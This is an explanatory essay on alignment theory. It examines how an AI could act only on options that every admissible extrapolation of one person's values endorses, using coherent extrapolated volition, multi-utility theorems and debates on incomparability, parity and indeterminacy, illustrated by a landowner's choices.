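# Acting only on options that every admissible extrapolation of a person's values endorses

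## Why one person's extrapolated values may have several answers

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would want if they were better informed, had more time to think and understood themselves better. The idea matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because what people request can differ from what they would want on reflection, and a very capable AI that served only the request could do its user great harm. But there is more than one defensible way to imagine an improved version of a person, and the improved versions may want different things. One cautious policy is for the AI to take only actions that all of them endorse.

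Suppose Mara owns a piece of land and has asked an AI to manage it as she would want on reflection. The AI could leave the land alone, clean the old well, divide the land between several uses, turn it all into woodland, or build homes there for her relatives. If Mara spent years reading and thinking alone, she would most want the woodland, and would rather leave the land alone than build on it. If she spent those years talking things over with her family instead, she would most want the homes, and would rather leave the land alone than plant woodland. Either way, she would like the well cleaned. Whether the AI may do anything more ambitious depends on what it means for the two extrapolations to agree.

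### The proposal to serve what a person would want

The best-known statement of the proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, and someone who knows where the diamond is does not help Fred by handing him box A.

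Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred simply gets the box he asked for. Fred would have been happier with box B, he will later wish he had chosen it, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B had he known the facts. All four descriptions favor the same box here, but they are different tests and can give different answers when the choice is harder. For example, someone who knows all the facts may decide to nurse a dying parent at home, and be less happy as a result but not regret it.

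Fred could be improved by thinking longer and better, as well as by knowing more simple facts. A person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate setup of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way, and prefer it, after another week's thought. Yudkowsky also wants the improved Fred to be more like the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky adds that people should grow up together in this way, since nobody becomes who they are by making every decision alone.

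According to an older version of the subject's wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky's writing helped to shape, he considered the paper obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, keeps the directions of improvement, which it lists as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity (self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control). It also warns that the scheme is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI. The underlying moral theory resembles older ones, including the ideal-advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton, according to Alignment Forum's page on extrapolated volition.

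Yudkowsky intended the full proposal for all of humankind, but its first step takes one person at a time. The AI starts from a model of Fred's mind, does what Yudkowsky describes as "something complicated", and arrives at Fred's volition. An idealization procedure specifies that complicated step by setting which facts Fred receives, how long he thinks, whom he talks with, and which of his wishes about himself come true.

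### Spread

Yudkowsky used the word *spread* for cases in which an extrapolation is unpredictable, intractable or random, so that several outcomes remain possible. For example, someone may predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. The 30 per cent may reflect quantum randomness, facts that are fixed but unknown, or a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

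Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain if denied it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how unreliable the steps that led to it are.

Spread is wider on larger questions than on one about bananas. Yudkowsky imagines asking a hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred living through different histories would probably write different AIs. Yet today's Fred would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, and presumably none of the later Freds would either, so they could all rule out some results while disagreeing about most of the design.

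### How the answers multiply

The most obvious reason a person's extrapolated values may differ is that the extrapolation procedures differ. A procedure that only corrected Fred's factual beliefs might leave his plan against Steve in place, if Steve really does hurt people. One that also granted Fred's wish to be rid of hatred would remove the plan. Most readers would agree on which procedure serves Fred better, but other design choices are less clear. Arbital notes that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others. The extrapolation described on Alignment Forum excludes arguments that "hack" the brain, as a rotating pattern of pixels might by changing someone's mind without giving them a reason. Whoever specifies a procedure therefore has to draw a line between argument and manipulation, and reasonable people could draw it in different places.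 Mara's answers differed depending on whether she reflected alone or with others.

A single extrapolation procedure can also give different answers. Suppose Mara is to hear every good argument about the use of land, and the procedure leaves the order open. If she hears the case for wild nature first, she may come to see developed land as wasted, and later take the case for housing as a case for wasting land. If she hears the case for housing first, she may see an empty wood as wasted land instead. She hears all the same arguments in either order. Arbital describes a similar sensitivity in someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could try to help by working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. But the answer might vary wildly with how one explains the circularity, and Arbital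 then advises falling back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own topping.

Decisions a person makes while reflecting can matter more than the order of arguments. Yudkowsky observes that doubt about what kind of person to become may affect millions of other decisions. The wish to be better can also narrow the spread of outcomes: somebody torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia. Some steps are hard to reverse. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes someone who explores a possible future world, comes to love it, and overwrites their original objections. A value lost this way tends not to return. The essay treats such a loss as an error to guard against, and often it will be, but to the person with the new outlook it looks like progress.

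In other cases, the value itself can be extrapolated in more than one way, however carefully the extrapolation is done. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* supposes that people care about warmth and have always treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing. Someone who then learns that spiciness and temperature are different might go on to value either one, both, or neither. Each of these outcomes is stable, because a person who has reached it sees no reason, by their own values, to change.

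Arbital's proposed default is that when something valuable turns out to consist of something else, the value carries over to what it consists of, which here favours keeping both. But Arbital allows that the discovery might change how people feel about warmth altogether, and the default then no longer settles the matter. Requiring consistency does not settle it either. In the simpler case where heat turns out to be the motion of particles, a person who stops valuing warmth and a person who goes on valuing it are equally consistent, so a confused person cannot use consistency to decide which of them to become. New information created this choice, and it is not obvious that more information would resolve it.

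### What "coherent" refers to

In an August 2008 comment preserved in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky addressed the case where one person's reflection has several end points. He explained that "coherent" means an AI running on an extrapolated human "should only act on the coherent parts", not that an extrapolated volition must be coherent. Where there are "multiple attractors", or stable states that reflection might settle into, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". Satisficing avenues are courses that are good enough without being the best. On Mara's land, the AI presumably could not do anything now that would rule out either the woodland or the homes.

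Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives similar advice on a larger scale. When humanity's future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave options open and wait. If spread and muddle become too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

Others hold that the result for one person is simply "extrapolated volition", and that "coherent" describes the later work of combining many people. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* acknowledges that people often use the whole phrase for what one idealized individual would want. Habryka used it that way in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an April 2026 post about how one ruler's values might develop under reflection. The view that "coherent" applies only to combining people came up in the discussion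 of that post. On this view, each person's extrapolation settles its own conflicts and leaves none for the AI to handle. If someone's love of heat in the mouth can develop in four ways, the AI points this out to them, or to their idealized self, and asks how they want it resolved. They might ask for several extrapolations, with a percentage for each.

The original paper supports this well as a point about vocabulary. It defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions and separately requires that each person's volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But the definition of coherence counts only volitions that are free of muddle and spread on the matter at hand. Yudkowsky would not have needed that condition if every individual extrapolation gave a single clear answer.

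Mara's wish about how to be extrapolated can decide between solitary reflection and reflection with her family only if she has such a wish, and she may never have considered the question. To ask an improved Mara instead, the AI must first choose how to improve her, and each improved Mara may well endorse the process that produced her. Some people will have firm enough views about their own reflection to settle the choice, and the AI should then follow those views, but it would be surprising if everyone had them.

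Arbital discusses extrapolating the values of many people, and advises ignoring the places where the extrapolations fail to cohere, but suspecting the method if they cohere nowhere, not even in wanting to stay alive. The advice also applies to one person. If no two versions of Mara shared a single preference, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the extrapolation procedures.

### Utility functions and the question of agreement

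To act only on the coherent parts, an AI needs a precise description of what each extrapolation wants. The standard tool is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. An option may lead to several outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their numbers, weighted by probability. For an option *a*, possible outcomes *o* and a utility function *u*,

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o).$$

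A utility function represents a person's ranking of options if they always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. Let u1 be the utility function for Mara's values after she reflects alone, and u2 the one for her values after she reflects with her family.

| Option | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the well | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed use | 3 | 3 |
| Woodland | 10 | −2 |
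| Homes for relatives | −2 | 10 |

The numbers get their meaning from choices under risk. Suppose a planting scheme produces the woodland with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the land as it was. On u1 its expected utility is 10*p*, against 3 for mixed use, so the solitary Mara prefers the gamble whenever the chance of success is above 30 per cent. On u2 its expected utility is −2*p*, so no chance of success makes it worth trying. Doubling every number in the u1 column and adding 5 gives 20*p* + 5 for the gamble and 11 for mixed use, but the threshold is still 30 per cent. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and only the ranking of options, including gambles, matters. So the two tens in the table don't show that one Mara wants her woodland exactly as much as the other wants her homes.

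Actual people do not have utility functions, as Arbital acknowledges. Someone whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms run in a circle could have one only if onions had a higher utility than themselves. Describing an extrapolation by a utility function assumes that reflection has removed such circles. This is a large assumption, but it leaves the problem in its simplest form, in which Mara's values yield two different rankings, each consistent.

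The function u1 ranks the woodland first, while u2 ranks the homes first. Both rank cleaning the well above leaving the land alone, and mixed use above either. An AI that waited for both functions to rank the same option first would always leave Mara's land alone. An AI that required only an improvement on leaving it alone could clean the well or go straight to mixed use, though neither function ranks either of these first. We therefore need to specify what the two functions must agree on before the AI acts.

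## Representing the possible extrapolations as a set of utility functions

Agreement is easiest to define for two options at a time. The admissible set, *U*, contains the utility functions produced by all the acceptable idealization procedures. One procedure may contribute several functions, as it would if the order of Mara's reading changed what she ended up wanting. Option *x* is better than option *y* if every function in *U* gives *x* the higher expected utility:

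$$x\succ y \iff EU_u(x)>EU_u(y)\ \text{ for every } u\in U.$$

In that case *x* dominates *y*. Mara's admissible set contains only u1 and u2, so one option dominates another if it has the higher number in both columns of her table.

The five options form ten pairs. Both functions rank mixed use above cleaning the well, and cleaning the well above leaving the land alone, so they agree on the three pairs these options form. They disagree on the other seven pairs, which all include the woodland or the homes, because each of those two options comes first on one function and last on the other.

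The relation is transitive. If *x* has a higher number than *y* in every column, and *y* has a higher number than *z* in every column, then *x* has a higher number than *z* in every column. But the relation is not complete, because for some pairs it neither puts one option above the other nor counts the two as equally good.

The numbers, including the −2 that u1 gives the homes, describe choices under risk. The Mara who reflected alone would be indifferent between leaving the land as it is and a scheme with a one-in-six chance of producing the woodland and a five-in-six chance of producing the homes.

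### Utility theory without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem says that a single utility function represents a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of different outcomes, if those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence and continuity axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that one may doubt whether people can always compare two options. Without completeness, they thought, the theory would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they left for another time.

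Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume completeness. He doubted that rationality requires a person to be able to compare every pair of options. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the lottery if the chances were reversed, and be unwilling to name the exact chance at which their preference changes.

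Aumann still used a single utility function, but weakened the requirements on it. If the person prefers *x* to *y*, the function must give *x* the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, it must give them the same expected utility. It may also rank pairs that the person does not. In the example of Mara's land, both u1 and u2 meet this standard. An AI that maximized u1 would respect all three rankings that the two functions share, but it would plant the woodland, which u2 ranks last. Nobody could tell from u1 alone which of its rankings were shared.

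Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of the original theorems was false as stated. The theorem is true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Mara's case meets this condition because there are two functions and expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

### The multi-utility theorem

Recovering all of a person's incomplete preferences, and only those, requires a set of utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out when such a set exists. Their relation "at least as good as" between lotteries must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself, but two lotteries may be unranked. The outcomes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does.

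Under the independence axiom, if *p* is at least as good as *q*, then giving Mara a coin toss between *p* and a third lottery *r* must be at least as good as giving her a coin toss between *q* and *r*. The same holds for any other fixed chance of getting *r*. Under the continuity axiom, if two sequences of lotteries each converge to a limit, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in the second, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second.

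The theorem is that a relation satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a set of continuous utility functions such that

$$p\succsim q \iff EU_u(p)\ge EU_u(q)\ \text{ for every } u\in U.$$

It is easy to show that any such set produces a relation that satisfies the axioms. It is harder to prove the converse, that whenever someone's incomplete preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a set of utility functions whose shared rankings are exactly those preferences.

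The theorem does not imply that each function in the set represents something the person might come to want. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, in a working version issued under the pseudonym Manolo Sr. (2002), includes a theorem about how far the relation determines the set. Changing the zero and unit of any function leaves every comparison the same. Adding the average of two functions to the set also changes no comparison, because an option that has higher utility than another under both u1 and u2 also has higher utility under their average. So someone who knew only which options the two Maras agreed on could not work out what each of them wanted, and an AI needs the idealization procedures to do that.

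The theorem also differs slightly from the relation we began with. Suppose a version of the mixed-use plan includes a bench, which matters to Mara only if she has reflected with her family, so that its values are (3, 4). Under the theorem, this version is better than plain mixed use because it is at least as good on both functions and better on one. Under our relation it is not, because the two plans have the same value on u1. If the bench added even a tiny amount on u1, it would be an improvement under both definitions. But our relation stops ranking the two plans when that amount reaches zero, which the continuity axiom forbids.

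Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, proved a theorem for the stricter relation. It replaces the continuity axiom with one that requires a strict preference to survive any sufficiently small change in the lotteries. Evren acknowledges that, under the strict relation, a tie in one utility function blocks an improvement even when no function ranks it as worse. But the strict relation suits a policy of acting only on what every extrapolation endorses, because an extrapolation that is indifferent to an option does not endorse it.

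### Starting from a bare ranking

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) does not use lotteries. It starts from a list of pairs of alternatives in which someone considers one at least as good as the other. Moving from the worse alternative to the better one is a favorable move, and moves can be added together. A utility function is admissible here if it gives no favorable move a negative value. With finitely many alternatives, every admissible function ranks *y* at least as high as *x* exactly when the list, with transitivity applied, implies that *y* is at least as good as *x*. With infinitely many, every admissible function may also give a nonnegative value to some combinations of moves that the list does not imply but that are limits of combinations it does imply.

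Aryal's contribution is therefore to construct the whole set of compatible utility functions from the ranking itself, without assuming independence or continuity. The paper credits Aumann with representing incomplete preferences by sets of functions, but Evren and Dubra et al. both point out that Aumann's representation used only one function.

"Admissible" means something different in Aryal's procedure from what it means for Mara. Suppose we told the procedure only that mixed use is better than cleaning the well, and cleaning the well better than leaving the land alone. The resulting set would include u1 and u2, but also a function that gives the woodland −1,000, even though there may be no acceptable extrapolation of Mara that produces it. Such additional functions matter when there is risk. Suppose a mixed-use plan has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and leaving the whole property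 as woodland. Its expected utility is 3.7 on u1 and 2.5 on u2, so it still dominates cleaning the well, which has 2 on both. With the woodland at −1,000, the plan would be far worse than cleaning the well, so the functions in the set would no longer all favour it. An AI that kept only the shared ranking of outcomes would therefore miss some of what the two Maras agree on.

### Why unranked options are not equally good

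Neither the woodland nor the homes dominates the other, so the relation leaves them unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. A small improvement to the woodland shows the difference. Suppose a better choice of trees raises it from (10, −2) to (10.5, −1.5). The new woodland dominates the old one, so if the old woodland were exactly as good as the homes, the new one would be better than the homes. But it is not, because it scores −1.5 on u2 and the homes score 10. To dominate the homes, the original woodland would need to gain more than 12 on u2.

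On Evren's definition, two options are equally good only if each function gives both the same expected utility. Even the smallest improvement to one option on every function would break the tie. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preferential gap" for a pair in which neither option is preferred and the two are not equally preferred.

The difference affects what an AI learns from an answer like "I can't say". Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, observes that systems trained on human comparisons usually take such an answer to mean either that the person gave no information or that the options are about equally good. Eckersley proposes a third interpretation, that the person is torn between objectives that cannot be traded off against each other. If the AI managing Mara's land mistook a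 gap for a tie, a small discount on saplings would be enough to make it plant the woodland.

Philosophers use the same test, usually called the small-improvement argument, to show that some valuable things are incomparable, but not all of them accept it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in terms like "better than". Gustafsson (2013) also argues that it fails, because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. The arithmetic still shows that u1 and u2 jointly leave the woodland and the homes unranked. But these objections limit what we can conclude about Mara, because the test leaves open whether neither use of the land is better for her, or one is better and the functions don't show which.

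### The parallel with sets of probabilities

Decision theorists first encountered much of this structure when they studied uncertain beliefs. In the theory of imprecise probability, someone whose evidence is too limited to support exact probabilities has a set of probability functions and one utility function. In Truman Bewley's version, the person prefers *x* to *y* only if *x* has the higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. The representation of extrapolated values instead uses one probability function and a set of utility functions. Evren describes the first case as indecisiveness in beliefs and the second as indecisiveness in tastes. Isaac Levi's theory of value conflict draws on the same parallel.

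Suppose Mara's values were settled and only the climate was in doubt. In a wet future the woodland would be worth 10 to her and the homes −2, because they would flood. In a dry future the homes would be worth 10 and the woodland −2. The other three options would have the same values as before in either future. One forecaster is certain of a wet future and another of a dry one. The expected utilities of the options on each forecast are the numbers in Mara's original table, so the same three pairs are ranked.

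We can therefore compare two options under each member of a set of utility functions, as we did with a set of beliefs. Transitivity, the gaps and the small-improvement test also carry over from beliefs to values, but a common scale does not. In the climate case, both columns come from one utility function, so a 10 in the first column is as good for Mara as a 10 in the second, and exactly as much is at stake with the woodland as with the homes. With u1 and u2, comparing the amounts at stake has no meaning until someone fixes a common zero and unit.

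Using a single probability function is a simplification. It lets the AI supply the probabilities, so the two Maras differ only in what they want. In practice, they might also disagree about how likely young trees are to survive. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau studies preferences that are incomplete in both beliefs and values, and finds that the two are then hard to separate. Without completeness, a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty no longer guarantees that separation. The functions that represent the preferences may value the same outcome differently in different states of the world, and some may not split into a probability function and a utility function. Nau has to strengthen another axiom to get a set of probability-utility pairs. Mara's AI avoids this difficulty only if it can settle the factual questions separately from her values.

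### Whether reflective values take this form

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing a person's values by a utility function at all, partly because a utility function assumes that every pair of options is comparable. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to judge which is better, even after reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

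This is a good objection to using one function, but a set can accommodate it. Suppose that even the Mara who reflected alone could not rank the woodland against mixed use. We could represent her by two functions that rank this pair differently, and put both into *U*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend vector-valued utilities, which list several numbers for each option, as Mara's table already does. But *U* would no longer show whether a gap came from one Mara's indecision or from a disagreement between two Maras, so an AI that needed this information would have to record it separately.

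They also complain that utility functions leave out a person's reasons. The −2 that u2 gives the woodland could mean that Mara's relatives need somewhere to live, or that they find dense woods oppressive. If someone proposes a wood with cabins, the AI cannot tell from the −2 what this Mara would think and has to consult the extrapolation again. The set records the results of reflection about particular options and is a poor guide to new ones.

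The objection is strongest for values that admit no trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a relation that James Griffin calls trumping, in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose the land holds a family grave, and Mara concludes on reflection that no other benefit could justify any risk of disturbing it. Proposed drainage works would bring a benefit of 1 if all goes well. A utility function that gives disturbing the grave a value of −999 favors the works whenever the chance of disturbance is below one in a thousand. A larger loss lowers that threshold but never to zero. Mara would refuse at any chance above zero and accept at zero, which violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function represents her.

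A set of functions does better if it includes arbitrarily large losses. Then, whatever the chance of disturbance, at least one function ranks the works below leaving the land alone, so the works never dominate. But when the chance is small enough, the function with a loss of 999 still ranks the works higher, so leaving the land alone does not dominate either. The set therefore ranks neither option above the other, although Mara firmly prefers leaving the land alone. An AI that acts only on unanimous endorsement would still leave the grave undisturbed, as she wants.

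The error matters when doing nothing puts the grave at risk. Suppose there is one chance in a million that erosion will expose it, and building a wall would remove the risk but lower every utility function by 1. Mara would want the wall. But on the function with a loss of 999, the wall prevents an expected loss of only about 0.001, so the functions disagree and the AI does not build it. Probably few people hold such values after reflection, since even walking across the land carries some tiny risk to the grave. For someone who does, the AI would need to compare the risks to the grave first, and use the utility functions only to choose between equally safe options.

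## Is the spread uncertainty about one answer, or the lack of a single answer?

Mara's admissible set contains what she would want after reflecting alone and what she would want after reflecting with her family, but it does not show how either relates to her true extrapolated values. The spread may be uncertainty, where one of u1 and u2 is correct but the AI does not know which. It may be indeterminacy, where no fact makes either of them correct. Or it may be chance, where reflection leads Mara to want the woodland half the time and the homes the other half. All three readings fit the same table of numbers, but they give an AI different reasons for acting or holding back.

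Isaac Levi drew a similar distinction for beliefs. Suppose we know only that someone's confidence in rain tomorrow is between 40 and 60 per cent. They may have an exact degree of confidence, say 47 per cent, which we have measured badly. Levi calls this imprecision. Or they may have no exact degree, so that the range describes their state of mind completely, which Levi calls indeterminacy. A better measurement would narrow the range only in the first case.

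### What the 2004 definition covers

Two of the three sources of spread that Yudkowsky listed are uncertainty about an answer that exists but that the AI doesn't know. Whether Mara's love of woodland survives reflection might depend on an unknown fact about her childhood, or the AI might have every fact it needs but be unable to finish simulating years of family conversation. The third source, quantum randomness, is chance.

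All three concern how hard it is to predict the result of an extrapolation procedure that someone has already specified, so none of them is indeterminacy. But u1 and u2 come from two different procedures. The AI could know every fact, finish every calculation and predict both results perfectly, and it would still have two utility functions. An admissible set can therefore contain disagreement even when no single extrapolation has any spread.

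### The case for uncertainty

Many questions that seem open before an investigation turn out to have an answer. Fred did not know which box held the diamond, but that did not make his volition indeterminate between the boxes. Someone who cannot say today whether they would want woods or homes may find the answer obvious after a month's thought. In that case, a designer who called the question indeterminate on the first day would have given up too early.

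It is harder to believe that there is a hidden fact about which idealization procedure is right. The best support for such a fact comes from epistemicism, Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, which J. Robert G. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* considers as a guide to moral choice. According to epistemicism, a row of color patches running from blue to green contains a last blue patch, although nobody can find out which it is. The boundary depends on how a whole community uses the word "blue", and slight changes in usage would move it. So even a correct belief about the boundary could easily have been false, and does not count as knowledge. In the same way, "what Mara would want on reflection" might pick out exactly one procedure, even though nobody could identify it.

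Williams objects that this explanation fails for moral words. Two communities could be alike except that one calls acts permissible according to their consequences and the other according to Kant's categorical imperative. A visitor from one to the other would conclude that the two disagree about what is permissible, not that they mean different things by the word. If the meaning of "permissible" stays fixed through such a large change in usage, small changes in usage cannot explain why its boundary is hidden. The same seems true of "acceptable" in "acceptable idealization procedure", since people who accept different procedures take themselves to disagree. Anyone who believes in a single correct procedure therefore needs another explanation of why nobody can find it.

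### Indeterminacy as vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome begins by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colors from pure red to bluish purple. Colors near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colors near the purple end are definitely not, and for some in between there is no definite answer. Broome analyzes such cases by supervaluation, a theory on which a vague term can be made precise in many ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

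We can treat u1 and u2 as two ways of making "better by Mara's extrapolated values" precise. "Mixed use is better than cleaning the well" is then definitely true, because it is true on both. "The woodland is better than the homes" is true on u1 and false on u2, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But "either the woodland is better than the homes or the homes are better than the woodland" is definitely true, because one half of it is true on each function. Supervaluation thus allows that one of the two uses is better even though nothing settles which.

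Broome argues for this view with a case from Sartre, in which a student in wartime France can stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage, then takes a more dangerous one the next day, when it is the only one available. Each choice was permissible if neither passage was better or worse than staying, yet something seems to have gone wrong, because he could have had the safer passage.

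If the comparison is merely vague, every sharpening ranks either the safe passage above staying or staying above the dangerous passage. So the student definitely chose wrongly on one of the two days, though there may be no fact about which. The same is true of Mara's functions. Suppose she turns down the improved woodland, worth (10.5, −1.5), for the homes, and later trades the homes for the original woodland. Her first choice was a mistake on u1, and her second was a mistake on u2.

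I think this only modestly supports vagueness, because it is not clear that the student does anything wrong. Broome finds it reasonable for someone who regrets staying to take the dangerous passage, even if doing so requires a sacrifice.

### Indeterminacy as parity

Ruth Chang holds that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity is neither ignorance of which is better nor vagueness in "better". If the woodland and the homes are on a par, it is false that either is better. Chang points out that an arbitrary ruling can settle a borderline case of baldness but does not seem to resolve a hard choice between careers.

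Wlodek Rabinowicz explains when this happens. As Broome describes his account, one option is better than another if it is fitting to prefer the first. Where neither is better and they are not equally good, it is typically permissible to prefer either. On this account, u1 and u2 represent preferences that Mara may permissibly have. Mixed use is better than cleaning the well because all her permissible preferences rank it higher. The mathematics is the same as before, but neither function is a candidate for being the correct one.

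Broome once had a general argument against parity, based on what he called the collapsing principle. The principle says that if it is definitely false that X is redder than Y, but not definitely false that Y is redder than X, then Y is definitely redder than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, although he still thinks it may hold in common cases.

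Vagueness and parity may also occur together. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out other kinds of incomparability, and adds vagueness to a model that contains several of them. Mara's land could be an example if the woodland and the homes were on a par but it was vague how large an improvement would end the parity. On either account, nothing makes u1 rather than u2 the correct description of Mara, so an AI that adopted one of them as her true values would be adding something of its own.

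### The case for chance

Suppose Mara really is going to spend next year reading about land, and random events will decide which arguments she meets first. She has an even chance of coming to want the woodland or the homes. Nobody can know the outcome yet, but we can naturally treat it like any other uncertain future event. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, whose view Williams discusses, hold that it can be indeterminate whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow and that ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude. Mara's AI can therefore prepare for both outcomes in proportion to their chances, or wait for her to finish reading.

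Most extrapolations, however, never take place. If Mara is not going to spend the year reading, the frequencies describe only imagined runs of a procedure, and its designers may have chosen those frequencies. Suppose they order her reading by tossing a fair coin, then switch to a coin that puts wild nature first nine times in ten. The procedure would produce u1 more often, but Mara would not have changed. Frequencies are better evidence about her if they come from her own unsettled character, as when she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If they come from the design of the procedure, the disagreement is a case of indeterminacy.

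### Telling the readings apart

One test is whether unlimited computation and complete information would shrink the set. If the AI hadn't finished a calculation, finishing it would remove the wrong functions. If reflection is a chance process, more computation would give the exact frequency of each outcome but not predict which one occurs. If the functions come from two equally acceptable procedures, functions from both would remain. The test is less reliable when the set doesn't shrink, because there could still be a single correct answer that is unknowable, the kind of fact epistemicists believe in.

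Another test is whether Mara would pay to learn the answer. Mixed use scores 3 on either function, and the use each function ranks highest scores 10 on that function. If one function is correct and an inquiry could identify it, she would do better with the inquiry than with mixed use as long as it cost less than 7 on each function. If nothing makes either function correct, there is nothing for the inquiry to find. Williams says more generally that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence seem out of place once someone knows that a question has no answer. Mara might still pay for a conversation that helped her make up her mind, but the conversation would create the answer.

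Regret is harder to interpret. The Mara who reflected alone would regret the homes on her land under any of the three readings, because u1 assigns them −2. It is better to ask whether a Mara who understood both extrapolations would think the AI had made a mistake. If u1 had been correct all along, building the homes was a mistake, like opening the wrong box. If the options were on a par, she might be sorry to lose the woodland but could not say the AI had made a mistake.

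Even a feeling of having narrowly escaped a mistake does not prove that there was a fact to get wrong. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* explains why settling an indeterminate question makes people anxious. Someone who decides that an ambiguous remark was a promise now believes that breaking it would be wrong, yet knows that they could just as easily have decided the opposite, so they must regard their own way of deciding as unreliable. Williams also argues more generally that the features Chang finds in choices between conflicting values appear in indeterminate cases where no values conflict. This weakens her case for treating parity as distinct from indeterminacy.

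The small-improvement test can also help distinguish uncertainty from indeterminacy. If Mara had exact probabilities for u1 and u2, and the woodland and the homes had equal expected value, any improvement to the woodland would break the tie. If she still finds the choice just as hard after an improvement, uncertainty with exact probabilities does not explain the difficulty. Imprecise probabilities might explain it, though, so the test does not establish indeterminacy either.

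### What uncertainty supports

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, compares two versions of the Cabinet, a device he borrows from Peter van Inwagen. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter it, and a person called Omega will come out. Before entering, Alpha can spend some money on a party or invest it to make Omega rich. In one version, Alpha has an even chance of surviving as Omega. Investing is worth 100 to him if he survives and −100 if he does not, while the party is worth 10 if he survives and −90 if he does not. The expected values are 0 for investing and −40 for the party, so he should invest.

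On the uncertainty reading, the AI can reason in the same way about Mara's land. If it thinks u1 and u2 are equally likely to be correct, and their numbers share a common scale, the woodland and the homes each have an expected value of 4, and mixed use has 3. The AI would plant the woodland or build the homes, despite a 50% chance that Mara would have preferred it to leave the land alone. Finding suitable probabilities and finding a common scale are further problems.

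But averaging may not be right for every kind of uncertainty. Williams thinks that people should average over unknown facts but set aside uncertainty about what is valuable. An AI that doesn't know how a calculation about Mara will come out is uncertain about a fact, but uncertainty about which procedure is the right way to improve her looks more like uncertainty about value. So on Williams's view, even someone who believes there is one correct procedure might have no reason to average u1 with u2.

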